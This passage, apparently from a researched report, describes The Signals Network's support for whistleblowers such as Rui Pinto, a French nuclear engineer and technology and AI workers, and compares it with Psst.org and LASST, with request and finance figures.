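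She named only one case, that of Rui Pinto, a Portuguese hacker. In 2015 he started a website, Football Leaks, that published confidential files on the football business. He later gave 70 million documents to the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, and a group of European newsrooms used them to produce more than 1,000 articles on tax evasion, secret commissions and other practices. Police arrested him in Hungary in 2019, and Hungary extradited him to Portugal, where he spent about a year in jail. TSN supported his legal team, helped with public relations and worked for his release. His lawyer, William Bourdon, came from TSN's list.

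Pinto faced 90 charges. In 2023 a Lisbon court convicted him of nine crimes and gave him a four-year suspended sentence, according to ICIJ's *Whistleblower Rui Pinto given four-year suspended sentence in Football Leaks trial*. The most serious was attempted extortion. In 2015 he had offered to stop publishing documents about Doyen Sports, an investment fund, in exchange for between €500,000 and €1 million. He said he had only wanted to see how much the files worried Doyen, an explanation the judge found "not credible".

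She also accepted that his disclosures had served the public interest. The court suspended the sentence partly for that reason, and because he had taken no fee from journalists, expressed regret and helped the police, Philippin reported in *Football Leaks whistleblower Rui Pinto handed four-year suspended prison term*. Philippin wrote for Mediapart, which had published the leaks and calls Pinto a whistleblower.

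Pinto's lawyers also call him a whistleblower, but the word does not fit well because he never worked for the organisations whose files he took. He was an important source, and he did meet TSN's 2018 test of public interest and personal risk. But Doyen's complaint had led to his arrest, and TSN was campaigning for his release before any court had weighed the evidence on the extortion accusation against him.

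In 2026, a court acquitted Rui Pinto of all 241 charges in a second trial. The Constitutional Court then rejected the prosecutors' appeal, finding that they had harmed his dignity and his rights of defence, according to RTP's *Tribunal Constitucional rejeita recurso do Ministério Público no caso Rui Pinto* (2026). Prosecutors continued their challenge later that month, according to Record's *Caso Rui Pinto* (2026).

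In September 2026, a Premier League commission found that Manchester City had concealed more than £900 million in contributions from its owners. Pinto's leaks had helped start the process that led to this finding. Gallagher (2026) reports in *Football Leaks founder Rui Pinto in talks over UK cooperation deal* that in November Pinto was appealing a decision to end his witness protection in Portugal, while his lawyers discussed possible cooperation with British authorities.

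### "Hugo" and help before publication

Hugo easily fits the definition of a whistleblower. He was an engineer at the Tricastin nuclear power station in south-eastern France, which the power company EDF operates. He said that EDF had concealed or played down malfunctions there and harassed him. He repeatedly warned his employer, wrote to the environment minister and filed a criminal complaint in October 2021, according to AFP's *France probes alleged nuclear power cover-up* (2022). *Le Monde* published his story that November.

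By then TSN had begun to give Hugo legal support and help coordinate media coverage, according to The Signals Network's *Impact*. Under the 2018 rule it would have waited until the story was out. The rule had been loosening since at least 2019, when Editor & Publisher described the programme as open to people who were still looking to share information. When the Plasma Files appeared, TSN had already given legal support to some of the whistleblowers, but this may not have broken the rule, since the French ones had been public for years. Hugo's case is the first clear departure from it. Early in 2022 the content moderator Daniel Motaung also had TSN's legal support before he spoke to *Time*.

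Sources benefit because a lawyer can help them most while they are still deciding what to disclose and to whom, which is when Stark had lost his lawyer. The risk, which had made Halgand-Mishra cautious in 2018, is that someone might force TSN to reveal what it knows. TSN also had to decide whom to back before reporters had finished checking the claims.

That risk was fairly safe to take in Hugo's case because he had complained to EDF so often that the company probably knew who he was, even though the public did not. An unidentified employee with a copied file would have had far more to lose.

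Lindgaard (2022) reported in *Nucléaire* that police searched the power station on 27 and 28 September 2022 and also searched offices of the nuclear safety regulator. The investigation grew out of a complaint Hugo had filed before *Le Monde* published, so press coverage alone did not cause it. The searches show that investigators took him seriously, but not that EDF broke the law. Hugo singled out TSN's psychological support, without which he "would not have had the strength to continue".

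### The end of media coordination

TSN stopped coordinating media consortia after 2022. It has not explained why, saying only that the experience helps it support whistleblowers who work with one or more newsrooms. A likely reason is that the consortia were no longer bringing it many people to protect. The last consortium had needed outside money and had involved no whistleblower, and Hugo and Pinto had reached the press by other routes.

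## The growing work with technology and AI employees, 2021 to 2026

TSN's 2018 call on "big data" was addressed to people inside technology companies, but the consortium soon moved on to plasma machines and tax letters. TSN's work with technology employees grew mainly through a free guide to their rights and support for individuals.

### Platform rules and the Tech Worker Handbook

While running TSN, Halgand-Mishra also worked on the regulation of online platforms. In November 2020 the Forum on Information and Democracy, which RSF had helped create, published a report on "infodemics", meaning floods of false or misleading information. She led the team that drafted its 250 recommendations, many of which would require platforms to let outsiders examine how they work. Without laws that require this, the public depends largely on employees who are willing to reveal it. The Signals Network's *Our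 Team* page also lists her as a senior fellow of CIGI, a Canadian think tank, with expertise in platform regulation.

The Tech Worker Handbook, a free website for such employees, went online in October 2021. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had worked at Google, Facebook and Pinterest, led the project. She had broken a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids revealing certain information, to accuse Pinterest of racism, sexism and pay discrimination. According to The Tech Worker Handbook's *Contributors*, her consulting firm created the site and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, funded it. TSN was the partner for the legal guide. Lioness, a group that helps people publish accounts of their employers, was a partner for the media guide, and other partners covered digital and physical security.

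The legal guide explains practical matters that an engineer would be unlikely to know. Some American agencies pay whistleblowers a share of the money they recover, but may turn down the second person to file the same claim. A flat legal fee is predictable but does not suit a case of uncertain length. A reader could use the guide to prepare questions for a lawyer, but not to determine whether her own NDA would hold up in court. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments* lists Shultz, several former Google employees, and lawyers including Wizner and Devine as contributors. TSN added a disclaimer that it did not encourage anyone to break the law and that the guide was not legal advice.

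Employment law differs by country, so the American guide was of limited use in Dublin, where several of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters. By November 2025 TSN also offered guides for the United Kingdom and Ireland, according to Halgand-Mishra's slides.

### Motaung, MacGann, Navaroli and Haugen

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor for Meta, which owns Facebook. For about $2 an hour he watched graphic material, including beheadings, and he developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Sama fired him in 2019 after he tried to organise more than 100 colleagues, according to The Signals Network (TSN). TSN gave him legal advice before *Time* published his story in February 2022 and psychological support afterwards. In *How to Prepare for the AI Whistleblowers*, Billy Perrigo, who reported the story, called the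 arrangement "a blueprint" for looking after sources.

Foxglove, a British legal non-profit that works with TSN, and the Kenyan lawyer Mercy Mutemi then filed a lawsuit against Meta and Sama in May 2022. Motaung's allegations include human trafficking, union busting, irregular pay and inadequate mental health support, according to Nothias (2026).

Kenyan courts spent more than two years on whether Meta could be sued in Kenya. In February 2023 a judge refused to dismiss the case against the company, according to JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023). The Court of Appeal agreed in September 2024 that moderators could sue Meta, according to The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*. Motaung expected a ruling on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed it without setting a new date, according to Capital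 FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026).

The case was still open in July, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. In August another 30 former moderators sued for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Motaung has spoken to British members of parliament and at a UNESCO conference, but there is no report that he has won a judgment.

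Mark MacGann was a senior executive at Uber from 2014 to 2016 and its head of public policy. In 2022 he gave *The Guardian* more than 124,000 internal documents, which the newspaper shared with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its partners in 29 countries. The documents showed how Uber had lobbied governments and dealt with its drivers. MacGann had done some of that lobbying, and said he had "helped sell a lie."

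TSN says it gave MacGann legal and advocacy support, a smaller role than it claims in Motaung's case. MacGann later addressed the European Parliament and lawmakers in Belgium, France and the Netherlands. He urged EU countries to back a directive on the working conditions of people who find jobs through apps, which the EU adopted in 2024. His evidence may have helped, but the European Commission had proposed the directive in December 2021, months before the leak became public.

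TSN had a larger legal role in the case of Anika Collier Navaroli, whom it represents. She was the most senior expert on Twitter's American safety policy team when a mob attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. She was one of two Twitter whistleblowers who gave evidence to the House committee investigating the attack, and she revealed her identity in *The Washington Post* in September 2022. In February 2023 she testified at a House hearing on whether Twitter had suppressed a story about the Biden family. She argued that the company had been too lenient and that its leaders "bent and broke their own rules" to protect dangerous speech. She credits TSN with making her disclosures possible.

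TSN had much less to do with the best-known of these disclosures. In 2021 Frances Haugen gave internal Facebook documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and the SEC. Whistleblower Aid represented her. She chose the *Journal* reporter Jeff Horwitz after she had "auditioned" him, and he played a central part in planning when and how the stories would appear, according to GIJN. Perrigo wrote that TSN helped her get her message out and supported her through the isolation of being a public whistleblower. TSN's policy paper *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* (2024) mentions its support for Motaung and Navaroli but does not mention any for Haugen.

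### The 2024 argument for insiders

TSN first argued in that paper that technology companies use trade-secret law, commercial confidentiality, intimidating lawsuits and broad NDAs to keep regulators and the public from learning what they do. As a result, employees are the main source of information about them. TSN claimed that the biggest revelations about large technology companies over the past decade had come from their own staff. It considered the need for information from employees most urgent in AI, because the technology was developing quickly and outsiders knew "precious little" about how AI companies operated.

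Employees who speak out also risk lawsuits and threats. TSN was supporting two people in disputes with Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and said Musk had a long history of suing whistleblowers. After Musk bought Twitter, he released internal documents that named Navaroli and her former colleague Yoel Roth. Both received death threats, and Roth fled his home. TSN dated this to December 2023, but the news reports it cited are from December 2022.

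TSN asked for free confidential advice for technology workers, fuller support for those who speak out, and help reaching the media and politicians. It also asked for limits on NDAs and stronger legal protection for people who go to the press.

The claim about employees is too broad. Human Rights Watch's findings on educational apps came from testing the apps, not from insiders. But Haugen's documents mattered because they showed what executives knew, which outside tests cannot do.

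TSN also wrote, incorrectly, that California's Silenced No More Act, which Ozoma had championed, had no equivalent outside the state. Washington State had passed a similar law in 2022. These laws let workers talk about discrimination and harassment despite an NDA, but they would not help an engineer who wanted to reveal an unsafe product.

TSN had little evidence specific to AI. Its examples were Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team. Google pushed Gebru out in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper, though it maintained that she had resigned. It fired Mitchell a few months later.

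According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports AI insiders, Daniel Kokotajlo put about $2 million of his shares at risk when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of leading AI companies warned in an open letter that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept people quiet.

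### Psst.org and a different method

TSN had prepared for such people by organising a panel in Italy in spring 2024, where Haugen, Shultz and Perrigo discussed how journalists could protect AI whistleblowers. Jennifer Gibson, the lawyer who ran TSN's Whistleblower Protection Program and had worked on Motaung's case, was among the speakers from TSN.

Gibson left TSN, and in September she co-founded Psst.org, a non-profit that lets insiders raise concerns collectively. Her co-founders were Rebecca Petras, who had headed TSN's operations, and Amber Scorah, who had been president of Lioness.

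Gibson explained her reasons in CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025). During the war in Gaza, three whistleblowers at Meta each had part of a story about how the company moderated posts. Two were working with different journalists and the third with a campaign group, and the story never came out. TSN's consortia might have helped, since all the partners saw every message, but TSN had stopped running them. Petras added that supporting a handful of whistleblowers one at a time would never bring out enough information.

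Psst opened an encrypted online deposit box called the "safe" on 20 January 2025. A user selects an industry, an employer and a subject, and describes the concern. The user can then ask to speak to a lawyer at once, or leave the information untouched until someone else submits something similar, so that nobody has to be the first to come forward. Psst's lawyers look for matches and put people in touch only if both agree.

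A lawyer holds the safe's decryption key, so an opponent could sue to obtain it, and TIME reported that a browser-based system is slightly easier to attack than an app such as Signal. Gibson accepts these weaknesses but thinks the alternative is riskier. Psst's first case, which revealed that Microsoft was selling AI to oil companies while promoting its value in cutting emissions, began before the safe opened, so it is not evidence that matching strangers works. Psst also helps individuals, as TSN does. According to GIJN, it found a lawyer for Attaullah Baig, a former WhatsApp security manager who sued Meta.

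### TSN's place among the AI support groups

AIWI's guide *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, last updated in November 2025, recommends both groups and also includes LASST, a legal group concerned with AI safety. All three give free legal advice before a disclosure and allow an anonymous first consultation.

| | LASST | Psst.org | TSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Safety of AI systems | Technology and AI | Technology, healthcare, other companies, government |
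| Where | United States | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Outside lawyers' fees | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Counselling and security | No | Yes | Yes |
| Living costs | No | Yes | Yes, but not long-term |

TSN is the least specialised of the three. It has arranged to use AIWI's experts in AI cases, according to AIWI's directory entry for TSN. An AI employee with a technical safety concern might do better to start with LASST, while one who has lost a job and needs counselling and help with rent would get more from TSN or Psst.

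TSN also has less reason than in 2018 to make sources wait until publication. It now has its own lawyers, whose conversations with clients are privileged, at least in American cases. It urges people to get in touch as early as possible.

Some of TSN's other limits fit poorly with its history. It tells AIWI's readers that it is not the best choice for national security cases, yet Halgand-Mishra joined because of Sterling, a former CIA officer. It also says it never accepts cases in which someone gathered information illegally, but it campaigned for Pinto, a hacker. TSN may have adopted this rule after taking on his case.

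TSN is not publicly known to have supported any employee of a leading AI company. In 2026 AIWI published studies of six named insiders at AI and large technology companies, including Haugen, and of 16 anonymous disclosures. It credited none of them to TSN. AIWI's directory includes "many other tech/AI anonymous whistleblowers" among TSN's clients but does not specify how many worked on AI. TSN keeps most of its cases secret. "I can't tell you who we put in a safe house this week," Halgand-Mishra wrote in an open letter (Halgand-Mishra, in *I can’t tell you what I’m working on*). TSN may well have helped people at AI companies, but outsiders cannot judge how many or how well.

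In 2025 TSN joined more than 20 organisations in endorsing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (The Signals Network's *TSN Supports Bipartisan Legislation to Protect AI Whistleblowers*). Senators from both parties had introduced the bill that May (U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)). It would protect AI employees who report dangers to a manager, a regulator or Congress. AIWI was still calling for its passage in July 2026. The bill does not cover disclosures to the press, which most of TSN's clients make or consider, although TSN had asked for such protection in 2024.

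In December 2025 TSN and Psst signed a letter urging Congress not to override state AI laws, even in exchange for that bill. The letter, published in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), argues that most protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, so removing the AI laws would leave employees with little they could safely report. It singles out California's SB 53, which protects warnings of catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken a law.

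Several whistleblowers contacted TSN because ChatGPT had recommended it, Halgand-Mishra writes in *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* (2026). She worried about how much they had told the chatbot, because an employer could ask a court for the conversation, and sharing it with a lawyer would not necessarily make it privileged.

### How much of the work is in technology

About a third of TSN's roughly 40 cases in the past year were in technology, according to AIWI's directory entry. The rest were in areas such as healthcare, the environment and food safety. TSN supported 40 people in 2024, so these figures are probably for that year, which would mean about 13 people with technology cases.

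The proportion may not have changed much. TSN counted 37 technology whistleblowers who asked for help between July 2022 and September 2023, or about 30 a year. In 2023 it received 102 requests from all fields, so technology's share was also a little under a third, though the periods do not match exactly and a request is not a case.

| Period | Requests for help | People supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 102 | 45 |
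| 2024 | 151 | 40 |
| January to June 2025 | 249 | 56 |
| 2025, up to November | 443 | 77 |
| January to March 2026 | 220 | No figure |

The figures up to mid-2025 come from The Signals Network's *289% increase in 2025!* (2025), and those up to November come from Halgand-Mishra's slides. She later put the rise in requests for the whole of 2025 at 268%, which implies about 555 requests.

The Signals Network (TSN) reported in *This is a wake up call* (2026) that requests in the first quarter of 2026 were 219% higher than a year earlier. But that comparison exaggerates the current growth, because the steepest rise came in the spring of 2025. TSN's figures imply about 25 requests in the first quarter of 2024, 70 in the first quarter of 2025 and 180 in the second quarter of 2025. *TSN Blog* later reported 420 requests over six months. If those months were January to June 2026, TSN received about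 200 requests in the second quarter, only slightly more than a year earlier.

In *Why requests from would-be whistleblowers are surging*, a TSN article, Rastello (2026) pointed to greater public awareness, referrals from chatbots, political pressure on American watchdogs and more corporate secrecy. US government workers were the only group she singled out as contacting TSN more often, so technology companies do not seem to have driven the surge.

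TSN's most prominent recent client is also from outside technology. Victoria Flores, a former commander in the sheriff's office of Riverside County, California, sued the sheriff in July 2025. She said her superiors had retaliated against her for raising concerns about deaths and the use of force in the county's jails. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law that requires the county to separate the jobs of sheriff and coroner. TSN welcomed the law, though it is unclear how much Flores's disclosures contributed to it.

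### Money and staff

TSN's income has not kept pace with demand. The figures below come from the tax filings collected by ProPublica.

| Year to June | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $144,875 | $200,604 | −$41,432 |
| 2021 | $455,916 | $284,568 | $129,915 |
| 2022 | $604,140 | $548,641 | $185,414 |
| 2023 | $2,160,371 | $859,596 | $1,486,189 |
| 2024 | $372,361 | $1,045,159 | $813,391 |
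| 2025 | $729,833 | $972,546 | $570,678 |

Over the three years to June 2025, TSN took in about $385,000 more than it spent, so the jump in 2023 and the deficits that followed were less dramatic than they look. The pattern may arise because American charities often record all of a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it.

In April 2025 the fund that pays whistleblowers' costs was nearly empty, and TSN considered cutting its programme and staff before donors responded to an appeal. TSN spent 7% less in the year to June 2025 than in the year before, even as requests for help rose sharply. In 2026 it admitted that it could not help everyone who asked.

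Halgand-Mishra still leads TSN but no longer runs it alone. Salaries other than the executive director's rose from about $16,000 in the year ending June 2021 to $378,000 in the year ending June 2025. Ewen, her former colleague at RSF, runs the Whistleblower Protection Program. Shultz joined the board in February 2025.

Donations made up 99% of revenue in the year to June 2025. The MacArthur Foundation is among the recent donors.
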